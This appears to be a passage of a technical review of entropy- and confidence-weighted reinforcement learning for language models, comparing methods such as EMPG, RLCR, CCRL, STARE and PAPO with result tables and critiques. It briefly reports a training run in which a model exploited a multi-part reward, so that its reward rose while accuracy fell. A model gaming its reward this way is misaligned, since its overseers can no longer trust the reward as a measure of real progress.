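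The team tested the two parts of EMPG separately on Deep Search, where a 32-billion-parameter model answers questions by searching the web. It trained on 17,000 questions, and the team sorted the test sets by whether they resembled the training data:

| Training | Familiar kinds of question | Unfamiliar kinds | All five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 63.5 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| With the factor *g* only | 63.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
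| With the clarity bonus only | 66.1 | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| With both (EMPG) | 66.6 | 63.3 | 65.3 |

(For the full method on unfamiliar questions, the paper prints 63.7, but its scores for the two test sets, 41.8 and 84.8, average 63.3.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that the bonus helps the model master familiar tasks, while the factor helps on new ones by teaching it not to overreact when it is unsure. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because most of the factor's gain on unfamiliar questions comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, so 5.6 points amount to seven questions.

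Only the factor tests whether confident steps deserve more weight, and its separate gain is 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 for the bonus. The factor also changes all four cases, so its benefit could come entirely from weaker updates on uncertain failures, which would be consistent with the four-way rule.

Wang and colleagues also report steadier training with EMPG. In the DAPO run on Deep Search, the KL loss, which measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, became erratic after about 240 steps, while with EMPG it stayed low. They took both models' scores from step 220, before the instability began, so it doesn't explain the difference in scores.

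### Calibration as the goal

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't encourage this, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write down a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after its answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), pays

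$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure in weather forecasting and similar fields. With a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. With a confidence of 0.5, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

One might fear that a model would deliberately give hopeless answers with a confidence of zero, which are perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then

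$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This increases with *p*, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true probability of being right. The proof depends on the Brier score being bounded. With a logarithmic penalty instead, a model that honestly reported a 50 percent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 it would earn by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting a zero percent chance.

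Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, some with the relevant paragraphs removed. The model answered 62.1 percent correctly, compared with 63.0 percent for a model trained only on correctness, but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other question sets, the RLCR model was slightly more accurate than the other model, and its gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46.

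The four-way rule is far from this goal. For any given chance of being right, it gives an uncertain answer a higher average reward than a confident one, even when that chance is 100%.

But RLCR uses a confidence number that the model writes, and entropy may be a poor substitute for it. Damani and colleagues also measured the ordinarily trained model's confidence by the average probability of its answer tokens. The gap was 0.36, almost as bad as for that model's stated confidence. They explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the answer tokens are nearly certain by the time it writes them.

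*From Meta-Thought to Execution* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses entropy, but only at selected tokens. Its method, Confidence-Calibrated Reinforcement Learning (CCRL), uses the highest entropy, *H*_max, among the numbers the model has computed, meaning those that don't appear in the question. A right answer earns α*e*^(−*H*_max) on top of its normal reward, and a wrong one loses β*e*^(−*H*_max). If α and β are 1, the amount added or subtracted is 0.85 for the peaked distribution, which has an entropy of 0.17 nats, and 0.25 for the uniform distribution.

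Despite its name, this reward doesn't favour calibration in the strict sense. The average extra reward is *s*(α*p* − β(1 − *p*)), where *s* is *e*^(−*H*_max) and *p* is the probability that the model is right. This is linear in *s*, so when α equals β, a model that is right 60 percent of the time does best by becoming completely confident, and one that is right 40 percent of the time does best by becoming as uncertain as possible. A Brier reward would instead be highest at 60 percent confidence for the first model and 40 percent for the second.

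Wang and Zhang's ablation is more useful, because it compares ways of measuring confidence while keeping the rest of the method fixed. The average accuracy over six sets of word problems, in percent, was:

| Model | No confidence reward | Highest entropy | Average entropy | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.95 | 77.33 | 75.43 | 75.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.31 | 84.50 | 81.95 | 81.98 |
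| Qwen3-4B | 83.85 | 84.72 | 83.35 | 83.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.63 | 84.50 | 83.88 | 83.97 |

Averaging the entropies, as most whole-answer methods do, worked worse than ignoring confidence on three of the four models. Using the highest entropy instead helped on all four, by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Most of the 2.2-point gain came from one test set, TabMWP, where the Qwen2.5 model's score rose from 64.5 to 73.9 percent.

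The full method also shifted confidence in the intended directions. On Llama, the share of wrong answers with a confidence score above 0.5 fell from 24 to 15 percent, and the share of right answers above that level rose from 20 to 32 percent. The baseline here had a different supervised stage before reinforcement learning, so the confidence reward may not explain the whole change.

### EDGE-GRPO: dividing by entropy

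*EDGE-GRPO* (2025) weights whole answers in the direction that calibration suggests. Across a range of models, about half of the wrong answers had below-average entropy, and nearly a third of the right ones had above-average entropy. The paper regards both as misplaced confidence. It divides each answer's advantage by the answer's entropy relative to its group:

$$A'_i = \frac{A_i}{H_i / \operatorname{mean}(H_1,\dots,H_G)}$$

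If the group's average entropy is 0.2, an answer with an entropy of 0.1 has its advantage doubled, and one with an entropy of 0.3 keeps two thirds of its advantage. The weight is positive, so it doesn't change the sign of an advantage. But it has no upper limit, so an answer with a tenth of the average entropy has its advantage multiplied by ten.

The experiments used 1,000 training problems, chosen either at random or for their difficulty, and 1,560 test problems. The full method also repairs wrong answers during training, sometimes by replacing them with a reference solution. Two of the variants in the ablation leave that part out and only make the model reflect on its mistakes, one with the entropy division and one without it:

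| Model and training set | Plain GRPO | With forced reflection | With reflection and entropy division | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, random | 40.3 | 42.6 | 45.8 | 48.1 |
| 7B, random | 46.5 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 49.3 |
| 1.5B, hard | 40.3 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 47.2 |
| 7B, hard | 47.7 | 40.3 | 45.2 | 53.2 |

Dividing by entropy helped in three of the four settings and hurt in one. With the larger model, accuracy was still below plain GRPO's in both settings. Much of the full method's lead therefore comes from the reference solutions, which give the model correct reasoning that it could not produce by itself.

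### ERR+: rewarding falls in entropy

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, reward changes in entropy instead of its level. They noticed that on AIME 2024, right answers showed sharper falls in entropy than wrong ones, as if the model had been weighing options and then committed to one. Their reward adds up all the falls during the reasoning, ignoring any smaller than 0.01, and divides the total by the logarithm of the length:

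$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_t \max(H_{t-1} - H_t - 0.01,\ 0)}{\ln(T+1)}$$

where *T* is the length of the reasoning in tokens. A right answer earns 1 + 0.3 × ERR, up to a maximum of 1.5. A wrong answer in the proper format earns 0.1 however its entropy moved. A second phase of training then favours answers that are short for their group.

This reward favours correct answers in which the model becomes uncertain and then resolves the uncertainty, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as encouraging decisiveness. Entropy can only fall if it has risen, so the falls and rises nearly balance over a long answer, and an answer that was confident throughout gets almost no bonus. The reward is therefore closer to the four-way rule than to EMPG.

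In a check for cheating on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the paper lists a total of 280.8 for the rewarded falls in an answer. With that total, the formula gives an answer of one to two thousand tokens a bonus of about 11, far above the cap of 0.5. If the training program follows the formula, nearly every right answer gets the maximum bonus, so the bonus can't distinguish between them.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged over five benchmarks rose from 64.2 percent with GRPO to 68.4 percent with ERR+, and answers became a quarter shorter. The 68.4 percent came from the best of four runs, which averaged 66.1 percent. Without the second phase, the score was 66.8 percent. Dividing by the length instead of its logarithm cut accuracy to 48.6 percent, below the model's 63.0 percent before training.

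*ETR* (2026), which aims to shorten reasoning, similarly gives right answers a bonus that depends on the trend of their entropy. Every wrong answer gets −1, so its entropy trend can't raise its reward.

### Rewarding confidence without an answer key

If confident answers are usually right, a model might improve by becoming more confident, with no answer key at all. Prabhudesai and colleagues test this in its purest form with their low-entropy reward, called RENT. They compared it with a reward for merely putting the answer in the required format, since models often lose marks that way. For a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the scores in percent were:

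| Reward | GSM8K | MATH 500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

Formatting explains some, but not all, of the improvement. However, the model trained on the test problems, without seeing their answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K, which has separate training problems. There, RENT beat the format reward on three of six models and fell slightly behind on the other three.

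Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that confidence tracked accuracy best in the last few tokens of an answer and hardly at all in the early ones. A weight based on an answer's average entropy includes the early tokens as well as the last few.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, published in March, examine the limits of such rewards. (They are a different team from the one behind HAPO.) Their analysis begins with a related reward, which pays for agreeing with the majority of sampled answers. If the majority answer has probability *p* and training runs to its optimum, the probability becomes

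$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With β = 1, a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.80 after one round and 0.92 after two. Real updates go only part of the way, but repeating them still leads to certainty, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority is right. He, Zuo and colleagues extend the analysis to confidence rewards and conclude that all of them sharpen the preferences that the model started with.

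In their experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on majority votes at first did as well as one trained with correct labels, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The team tuned five such rewards, and nearly every setting ended this way. Even the most stable setting collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewards based on entropy led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is highly predictable and lowers its average entropy.

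In 22 of 25 cases, training on a single problem only sharpened the model's output, making it surer of the answer it had started with, whether that answer was right or wrong.

The model stayed stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. This may explain part of RENT's success, since AIME 2024 has 30 problems and the AMC set has 83. The model even improved on AIME and AMC after training on 32 problems where almost every majority answer was wrong, perhaps because the training barely changed it.

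These failures don't directly apply to EMPG or EDGE-GRPO, where correctness still mainly determines the direction of the update. They matter more for CCRL, which changes the rewards themselves, so that in a group of correct answers, GRPO reinforces the more confident ones and suppresses the rest.

### How the methods treat the four cases

*MGE-PO* (2026) gives its largest bonuses to confident right answers, but its largest penalties to uncertain wrong ones. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) measures the entropy of a group of answers to the same prompt. It shrinks positive advantages in unusually confident groups, where they could make the model settle too early, and negative advantages in unusually uncertain groups, where they could stop it from exploring.

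In the table, "more" and "less" describe the size of the reinforcement or penalty compared with training that ignores confidence:

| Method | Unit and measure | Confident correct | Uncertain correct | Uncertain error | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way rule, Li and colleagues | Answer, entropy | Less | More | Same | More |
| GTPO and GRPO-S, Tan and colleagues | Token or answer, entropy | Less | More | Less | More |
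| Entropy term, Cheng and colleagues | Token, entropy | Same | More | Less | Same |
| HAPO, He, Wu and colleagues | Token, entropy | Less | More | More | Less |
| Most uncertain fifth, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* | Token, entropy | None | Same | Same | None |
| A3PO, Tang and colleagues | Token, probability | Same | More | Same | More |
| ACE, Xu, Sang and colleagues | Answer, change in probability | Same | Same | Somewhat more | More |
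| Group weighting, *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* | Group, entropy | Less | Same | Less | Same |
| EMPG, Wang and colleagues | Step, entropy | More | Less | Less | More |
| Entropy division, *EDGE-GRPO* | Answer, entropy | More | Less | Less | More |
| CCRL, Wang and Zhang | Answer, its least certain computed number | More | Slightly more | Slightly more | More |
| RLCR, Damani and colleagues | Answer, stated confidence | Same | Less | Slightly more | More |
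| Four-quadrant rule, *MGE-PO* | Answer, entropy | More | Slightly more | More | Slightly more |
| RENT, Prabhudesai and colleagues | Answer, entropy, no labels | Reinforced | Suppressed | Suppressed | Reinforced |

ERR+ doesn't fit these columns, because it looks at how entropy moves within a right answer.

Most of the methods that use labels penalise confident errors more than uncertain ones. The clear exceptions are HAPO, MGE-PO and training on the most uncertain fifth. The methods differ mainly in whether they give more weight to confident or uncertain correct answers.

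### Is the disagreement real?

Part of the difference comes from the unit being weighted. EMPG gives one weight to a whole step, which may contain a hundred tokens, and a step that is confident on average can still include a few uncertain ones. A program could give a confident step more weight and favour the uncertain tokens within it, which is compatible with the arguments for both EMPG and HAPO.

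Training also seems to affect steps and tokens differently. Wang and colleagues compared more than 9,000 ALFWorld steps before and after training and found that even steps with low initial entropy changed substantially. In earlier work on single tokens, training mostly changed the uncertain ones.

The unit doesn't explain every difference, though. The four-way rule and EDGE-GRPO both work on whole answers and measure entropy, but they weight right answers in opposite ways.

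Task length is a second difference. An agent that must get twenty steps right in a row will complete the task 36 percent of the time if each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and 82 percent of the time if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time. Extra weight on confident successes should make routine steps more reliable, which greatly improves results on long tasks. A competition problem is more likely to depend on one good idea, which the model may find only occasionally and with low confidence.

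Which answers should get more weight also depends on the aim. A model that solves every problem 30 percent of the time has a Pass@1 of 30 percent and a Pass@32 of nearly 100 percent. A model that always solves the same 40 percent of problems and never solves the others scores 40 percent on both. The second model suits someone who needs one dependable answer, and the first suits someone who can check many attempts. Each camp has mostly tested for its own aim. The papers on EMPG, EDGE-GRPO, CCRL and ERR+ report single-attempt accuracy, whereas Tan and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues and the ACE team emphasise results over many attempts.

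Extra weight on confident successes does not necessarily destroy variety, however. EMPG's factor reduces updates at uncertain positions, where entropy changes fastest, so it may slow the collapse, although the clarity bonus pushes toward predictable text. Weights on right answers can also help preserve entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, adjusting the weights of positive-advantage tokens according to entropy kept a Llama model's entropy at about 0.2 and improved its average accuracy, whereas entropy collapsed under plain GRPO.

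Entropy may be the wrong measure for some of these purposes. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) replaces it with a signal based on contrasting predictions. On prompts where GRPO's advantage is zero, this signal beat the entropy-based method of Le and colleagues by an average of 3.2 percent. Wang and Zhang's ablation also supports this, since whether their reward helped depended on whether it used the highest or average entropy.

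None of the experiments described so far reverses the weights on right answers while holding everything else equal. He, Wu and colleagues came closest when they trained on one class of tokens at a time, and training on uncertain tokens in right answers clearly worked best. But they worked with single tokens, one model and mathematics, the conditions most favourable to that result.

A fair test would use the same starting model, prompts, algorithm and error weights in every version, and vary only the weights on correct answers. One version would weight confident correct answers by 1.5 and uncertain ones by 0.5, a second would swap those weights, and a third would use 1 for both. The program should apply the weights after computing the advantages, so that they can't reverse an advantage's sign, and rescale them so that correct answers have the same total weight in every version. Running each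 version several times on both competition problems and agent tasks, and measuring Pass@1, Pass@k and calibration, would show whether the best choice depends on the task or whether one of the two approaches is wrong.

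## When does the weighting steady training, and when does it push exploration too far?

Extra weight on a few tokens can stop entropy from collapsing, but slightly too much can make it keep rising. In correct answers, Luo and colleagues raised the advantages of the most surprising tenth of tokens by 10 percent. Entropy climbed too high when they kept this weight on throughout training. Accuracy was better when they turned the same weight off whenever entropy exceeded a set level.

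### Four meanings of "stable"

Papers on this subject use at least four criteria for calling training stable, and a run can meet one and fail the others. The criteria are that the average reward varies little from step to step, updates stay bounded, entropy stays within some range, and accuracy doesn't fall late in training.

A smooth reward curve, which Li and colleagues reported for their weighted story writer, is weak evidence by itself. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a small-budget run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, because the model had learned to exploit a reward with several parts. A smooth curve also shows only that the average reward varies little between steps, and that variation is mostly noise. GRPO learns from the variation between answers to the same prompt, which disappears when entropy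 collapses.

It is easier to guarantee that updates stay bounded than that the policy won't collapse. If no weight exceeds 1.5, the weighting can increase a token's gradient by at most half. *EDGE-GRPO* divides by entropy, without such a limit. The flatter KL curves reported for EMPG are evidence that its updates stay limited in size, but many small updates in the same direction can still collapse a policy.

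In Verma's runs with a 14-billion-parameter coding agent, stable entropy was not enough for the model to learn. In the first run, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens. The second run avoided this collapse after Verma added a penalty for drifting from the original model and Clip-Cov, a method related to Cui and colleagues' KL-Cov that excludes the tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy from the update. In the third run, entropy was stable but the reward declined. The sixth run stayed stable for 146 steps, but the model learned nothing, which Verma attributes to tasks that were too hard for a model of that size.

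### Collapse and explosion in one search agent

Verma also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and changed the entropy control from one version to the next:

| Version | Entropy control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| 2 | Large entropy bonus | Entropy exploded and the text became incoherent |
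| 3 | Smaller entropy bonus | No stable level |
| 4 | Looser upper clipping limit | The collapse came later |
| 5 | Clip-Cov | Entropy oscillated near 0.73, then drifted down to about 0.64 |

In the first version, learning stalled while the program kept running. Verma describes the third version inconsistently, writing in one summary that the pressure towards collapse returned and in another that entropy exploded more slowly. A fixed bonus explains both outcomes, because it pushes equally hard at every step while the pressure it has to balance changes during training.

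The fifth version was "stable" only in a loose sense. Its entropy was almost four times the first version's starting level and was still falling when Verma measured it. Between steps 500 and 750, as entropy drifted down, accuracy rose by 5.6 and 8.4 points on two sets of questions. Each set had only about 36 questions, so these gains amount to two and three more correct answers. This version also used a looser clipping limit and a different reward, so Clip-Cov may not be the only cause of these results.

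Verma's entropy explosions came from a bonus, which keeps pushing entropy up even when every answer in a group is wrong. A positive weight on GRPO's advantages can't do that, because the advantages in such a group are all zero. The four-way rule behaves more like the bonus, because it can still reinforce uncertain answers when all are wrong, and its median threshold doesn't adjust to a general rise in entropy.

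### Why both failures feed themselves

Entropy collapse makes itself worse because training can't reinforce alternatives that the model no longer samples. If a useful alternative has a probability of 20 percent, a group of eight rollouts has an 83 percent chance of including it at least once. At a probability of 1 percent, that chance falls to 8 percent.

The feedback loop also amplifies increases in entropy. Once extra weight makes entropy rise, surprising tokens appear more often, including in correct answers, so a constant weight has a larger effect. Past some point, the added variety consists mostly of poor tokens, and correct answers become rare. When every answer in a group is wrong, the upward pressure on entropy stops, but there is also no signal that could bring the policy back.

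The critical weight does not always rise as entropy falls, contrary to the argument of Luo and colleagues. In the earlier three-token example (probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05), the critical weight was 2 with success rates of 60 and 40 percent. It stays at 2 when the distribution is more peaked, because the upward and downward effects shrink by the same factor. Low entropy does change the chance of seeing an alternative at all in a batch of limited size.

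Their experiments are more encouraging than the argument. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, entropy drifted below 0.2 under their version of GRPO. Under STARE, their full method, it returned to the target range from about step 3,500, and accuracy rose with it. A policy can therefore recover from low entropy, at least if entropy hasn't collapsed completely.

### Training in one direction only

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of over-exploration. They used the entropy-change theorem to predict whether each sampled token's update would raise or lower entropy. They then used GRPO to train one model on only the updates predicted to raise entropy and another on only those predicted to lower it, without changing the rewards or other settings.

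Entropy held steady or grew when training used only the entropy-raising updates, but the reward improved less. With only the entropy-lowering updates, the reward improved quickly at first, but entropy then fell and exploration later suffered. The paper shows these results as curves, without final scores.

The three-token example explains both outcomes. The entropy-raising updates reinforce unlikely tokens in right answers and punish the likely token in wrong ones. The other half does the reverse. With advantages of +1 and −1, the average change in the likely token's logit, per unit of step size, is:

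| Updates kept | Likely token succeeds more often (60% vs 40%) | Likely token succeeds less often (40% vs 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.064 | −0.064 |
| Only those that raise entropy | −0.128 | −0.192 |
| Only those that lower entropy | +0.192 | +0.128 |

Each half always moves the likely token's probability in one direction, whether or not that token is the better choice, and success rates affect only how fast it moves. When the model's first choice is right, the entropy-lowering half learns three times as fast as full training, which fits the quick early gains, but it also reinforces a wrong first choice. The model can learn which token is better only from the difference between the two halves.

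This gives a rough measure of when a weight goes too far. Suppose an algorithm multiplies the advantages of unlikely tokens in right answers by *W*. If the likely token succeeds at a rate *q*₁ and the others at a rate *q*₂, training moves away from the likely token whenever

$$q_1 - q_2 < \frac{W-1}{2}\,q_2$$

With *q*₂ at 50 percent and a weight of 1.1, this affects only positions where the likely token is better by less than 2.5 percentage points, so it does little harm. With a weight of 2, the limit rises to 25 points, so a choice that succeeds 70 percent of the time would lose probability to alternatives that succeed 50 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that advantages are equal in size and that the weight reaches every unlikely token, so it shows only the tendency. It agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that training diverged at weights of 2 or more.

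### A one-percent preference for confident answers

*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests two other ways of adjusting advantages. The first standardises each answer's average surprisal (the logarithm of its perplexity) within its group to get a score *w*, then multiplies the answer's advantage by 1 − 0.01*w*. An answer whose average surprisal is one standard deviation below the group's mean therefore gets 1 percent more weight.

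This favours confident answers, right or wrong, so it matches the four-way rule on errors but does the opposite on right answers. Deng and colleagues also tried the reverse, 1 + 0.01*w*. Entropy rose much higher, accuracy was lower, and about 7 percent of outputs on the test problems were defective, compared with about 3 percent when training favoured confident answers. The defects, which illustrate over-exploration, included missing or repeated final answers, garbled text and mixed languages.

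The reverse scheme gives more weight to uncertain errors as well as uncertain successes, so its failure isn't direct evidence against the four-way rule. The 1 percent adjustment also had a surprisingly large effect. Either the balance between rising and falling entropy is that delicate, as Luo and colleagues argue, or part of the difference is ordinary variation between runs.

The second adjustment is a bonus for tokens late in an answer, which enlarges the advantage of right answers and the penalty on wrong ones:

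$$A' = A + \operatorname{sign}(A)\,\gamma\,\sigma(r)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and *r* increases with the token's position. In a first test with γ = 1, entropy rose whether the bonus favoured late or early tokens, but accuracy was better with late ones. Because entropy could rise so fast, the team cut γ to 0.1 in the final method and applied the bonus for only 100 steps, starting at step 200, when progress had slowed. (The printed constants would make σ almost exactly 1 at every position, which would give all tokens the same bonus. A sign error is the likeliest explanation.)

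On four mathematics tests, a general 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.2 percent with GRPO, 46.0 with the perplexity weighting and 45.5 with the position bonus. A mathematics model of the same size averaged 51.6, 54.2 and 53.7, respectively. Both adjustments also left entropy higher than GRPO did late in training, so a preference for confident answers evidently doesn't have to speed up entropy collapse.

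### Small weights, schedules and feedback

The simplest safeguard is a small fixed weight, such as the 1 percent above. Larger weights are risky, and Tan and colleagues found that GRPO-S performed worse when they doubled the bonus. But a fixed weight that works early in training may not work later.

A schedule changes the weight at steps fixed in advance. The position bonus ran from step 200 to step 300, and A3PO's extra weights faded out over 200 steps. This limits how much the extra weighting can affect training, but the right time to change the weight depends on the model and the data, and a schedule doesn't adjust if entropy changes sooner than expected.

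Feedback sets the weight from measurements taken during training. STARE is the most thoroughly tested example. In the standard version, each step works as follows:

1. The model samples eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and the program computes GRPO's advantages.
2. The program averages the entropy over all tokens in the batch. If the average is 0.3 nats or more, it makes an ordinary GRPO update.
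3. If the average is below 0.3, the program ranks all tokens in answers with positive advantages by surprisal and selects the top 10 percent.
4. It multiplies the advantages of the selected tokens by 1.1, leaves all others unchanged, and makes the update.

If half of the tokens are in right answers, one token in twenty gets the extra weight. When entropy is above the target, STARE lets it fall as it usually does under GRPO, so entropy oscillates around 0.3. A two-sided version also multiplies the penalties on the most surprising tenth of tokens in wrong answers by 0.9.

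With the switch in place, the exact settings mattered less. Entropy reached the target range with any weight from 1.05 to 1.5 and any selected share from 5 to 20 percent. With a share of 40 percent, it settled lower, between 0.1 and 0.2. Based on the theorem, this may be because a selection that large must include many high-probability tokens, and reinforcing them lowers entropy.

### What STARE achieved

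Luo and colleagues compared STARE with an improved GRPO that averages the loss over tokens and filters out unanimous groups, as DAPO does. The average accuracy over six mathematics tests, in percent, was:

| Model | Improved GRPO | STARE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, already trained to reason at length | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| 7B, mathematics | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| 7B, with tools | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| 8B | 58.5 | 62.0 |
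| 14B | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| 32B | 56.1 | 60.7 |

The two-sided version added between 0.1 and 1.0 points. The paper reports large leads over DAPO, but most of its DAPO scores come from other papers, so the comparison with the improved GRPO is fairer. The tables don't show how much scores vary across repeated runs, but a gain of at least 3.4 points in all six settings is unlikely to be due to chance.

The long runs on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model are the most informative. Under the improved GRPO, entropy fell to nearly zero within 1,000 steps, and accuracy on AIME peaked at about that point and then levelled off. With STARE, entropy stayed near 0.3 and accuracy kept rising, with its best value at step 5,000. The gap widened over time:

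| Steps | AIME 2024, GRPO | AIME 2024, STARE | AIME 2025, GRPO | AIME 2025, STARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| 4,000 | 37.1 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 23.8 |

So most of the benefit came after the point where many published experiments stop. STARE also had the higher Pass@32 throughout, so its single-attempt accuracy was better without a loss of variety. The runs for the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were shorter, at more than 1,500 steps.

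At 1,000 steps, the version without the switch scored 36.7 and 18.9 percent, worse than STARE with the switch but better than GRPO, even though its entropy had risen well above the target. Moderate over-exploration was therefore less harmful here than entropy collapse.

More elaborate controls scored slightly lower than the fixed weight of 1.1. These included weights that grew while entropy was below the target and shrank while it was above, and switches that acted on single answers or tokens, where entropy is a noisier measurement.

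### Controlling the slope or the balance

Polarity-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, watches how fast entropy changes instead of how high it is. For the first 20 steps it trains normally and records the rate at which entropy falls, *s*_ref, which is negative. Later it compares the current smoothed rate *s* with that reference:

$$p = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{s-s_{\text{ref}}}{-s_{\text{ref}}},\,0,\,1\right), \qquad \omega_{\text{neg}} = \omega_{\min} + (\omega_{\max}-\omega_{\min})\,p^2$$

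The program multiplies entropy-lowering updates by ω_neg and entropy-raising ones by its inverse, which keeps the overall size of the updates roughly constant. For the 14-billion-parameter model, ω_neg ranges from 0.98 (ω_min) to 1.02 (ω_max). If entropy is still falling at its initial rate, *p* is 0, so entropy-lowering updates shrink by 2 percent and entropy-raising ones grow by 2 percent. If entropy has stopped falling, *p* is 1, so entropy-lowering updates grow by 2 percent and entropy-raising ones shrink by 2 percent. The two kinds of update get equal weight when entropy falls at about 29 percent of its initial rate, so PAPO controls the decline in entropy but doesn't prevent it.

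PAPO also switches off permanently once entropy drops below 30 percent of its early level, so if entropy falls sharply despite PAPO's small adjustments, no mechanism remains to restore it. STARE, by contrast, acts only when entropy is low.

Across six mathematics tests, PAPO averaged 1.4 points more than DAPO with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points more with a 14-billion-parameter model. It matched DAPO's final training reward in half the training time. Zhang and colleagues also tried stronger settings in each direction. The setting labelled as favouring exploration kept entropy higher, but the reward rose more slowly and ended lower. However, the published ranges don't match the labels, because under the formula the "exploration" range mostly strengthens the updates that lower entropy.

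On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), from Xu and colleagues, aims for no change in entropy at all. For each batch, the program estimates the total rise *U* from entropy-raising updates and the total fall *D* from the others, and computes

$$\lambda = \frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

It then multiplies the first kind of update by 1 + λ and the second by 1 − λ. If *D* is 3 and *U* is 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. This correction can be far larger than PAPO's 2 percent, and it requires no target or tuned weight.

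Exact balance can, however, also stop useful learning. If every position resembled the three-token example, λ would be 0.2, and the average push on the likely token would be 0.8 × 0.192 − 1.2 × 0.128 = 0. The model would stop learning that its first choice was the better one. In a real batch, the model can still become more certain at positions with a large difference between the options, as long as it becomes less certain at others by the same total amount.

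OPEFO also doesn't track the starting entropy, so errors in the estimate can add up over many batches. It uses Hao and colleagues' formula, whose predictions only loosely matched the size of measured changes. Xu and colleagues report that OPEFO had the best accuracy and the steadiest entropy of the methods they compared, on two models and six tests. However, OPEFO made one update per batch at a learning rate of 2.83 × 10⁻⁶, while some of the other methods made eight at 10⁻⁶, so entropy control wasn't the only difference.

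### Does steadier entropy mean better accuracy?

Avoiding collapse seems to help in long runs, but beyond that, the height of the entropy curve predicts accuracy poorly. Luo and colleagues tried eight variants of their method, all of which prevented the early collapse. After 4,000 steps, their scores on AIME 2024 ranged from 39.6 to 44.2 percent. The choice of tokens made much of the difference:

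| Tokens with extra weight | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (improved GRPO) | 37.1 | 17.7 |
| Surprising tokens in right answers (STARE) | 44.2 | 23.8 |
| Likely tokens in wrong answers | 39.6 | 21.6 |
| All tokens with a probability below 0.1 | 38.9 | 19.7 |

The second and third rows compare the two halves of the original idea, with confidence measured by surprisal. Extra weight on unexpected successes gained 7.1 and 6.1 points, and extra weight on confident errors gained 2.5 and 3.9. The tests are small, but the ranking agrees with the earlier calculation for a single confident error.

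No theory says what the target entropy should be. Luo and colleagues chose theirs by trying four values:

| Target | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.4 | 20.5 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 23.1 |
| 0.3 | 44.2 | 23.8 |
| 0.4 | 42.8 | 21.6 |

The best target value was chosen on the same problems used to report results, which slightly inflates the 7-billion-parameter model's scores. The bias should be smaller for the other models if they used the same value without further tuning. Even a target of 0.1 gave nearly half the gain, so the choice isn't critical within this range.

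STARE's entropy target probably won't carry over to other tasks. The mathematics model in Xu and colleagues' experiments began at about 0.25 nats, close to that target, but Verma's search agent started at 0.188 in one version and did best in another at around 0.7. Verma warns against comparing entropy levels across tasks for this reason. A new model or task therefore needs its own target, chosen on a large enough set of problems kept apart from the final test. By Verma's calculation, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500, while the scores for STARE's two best targets differed by only one point on AIME 2024.
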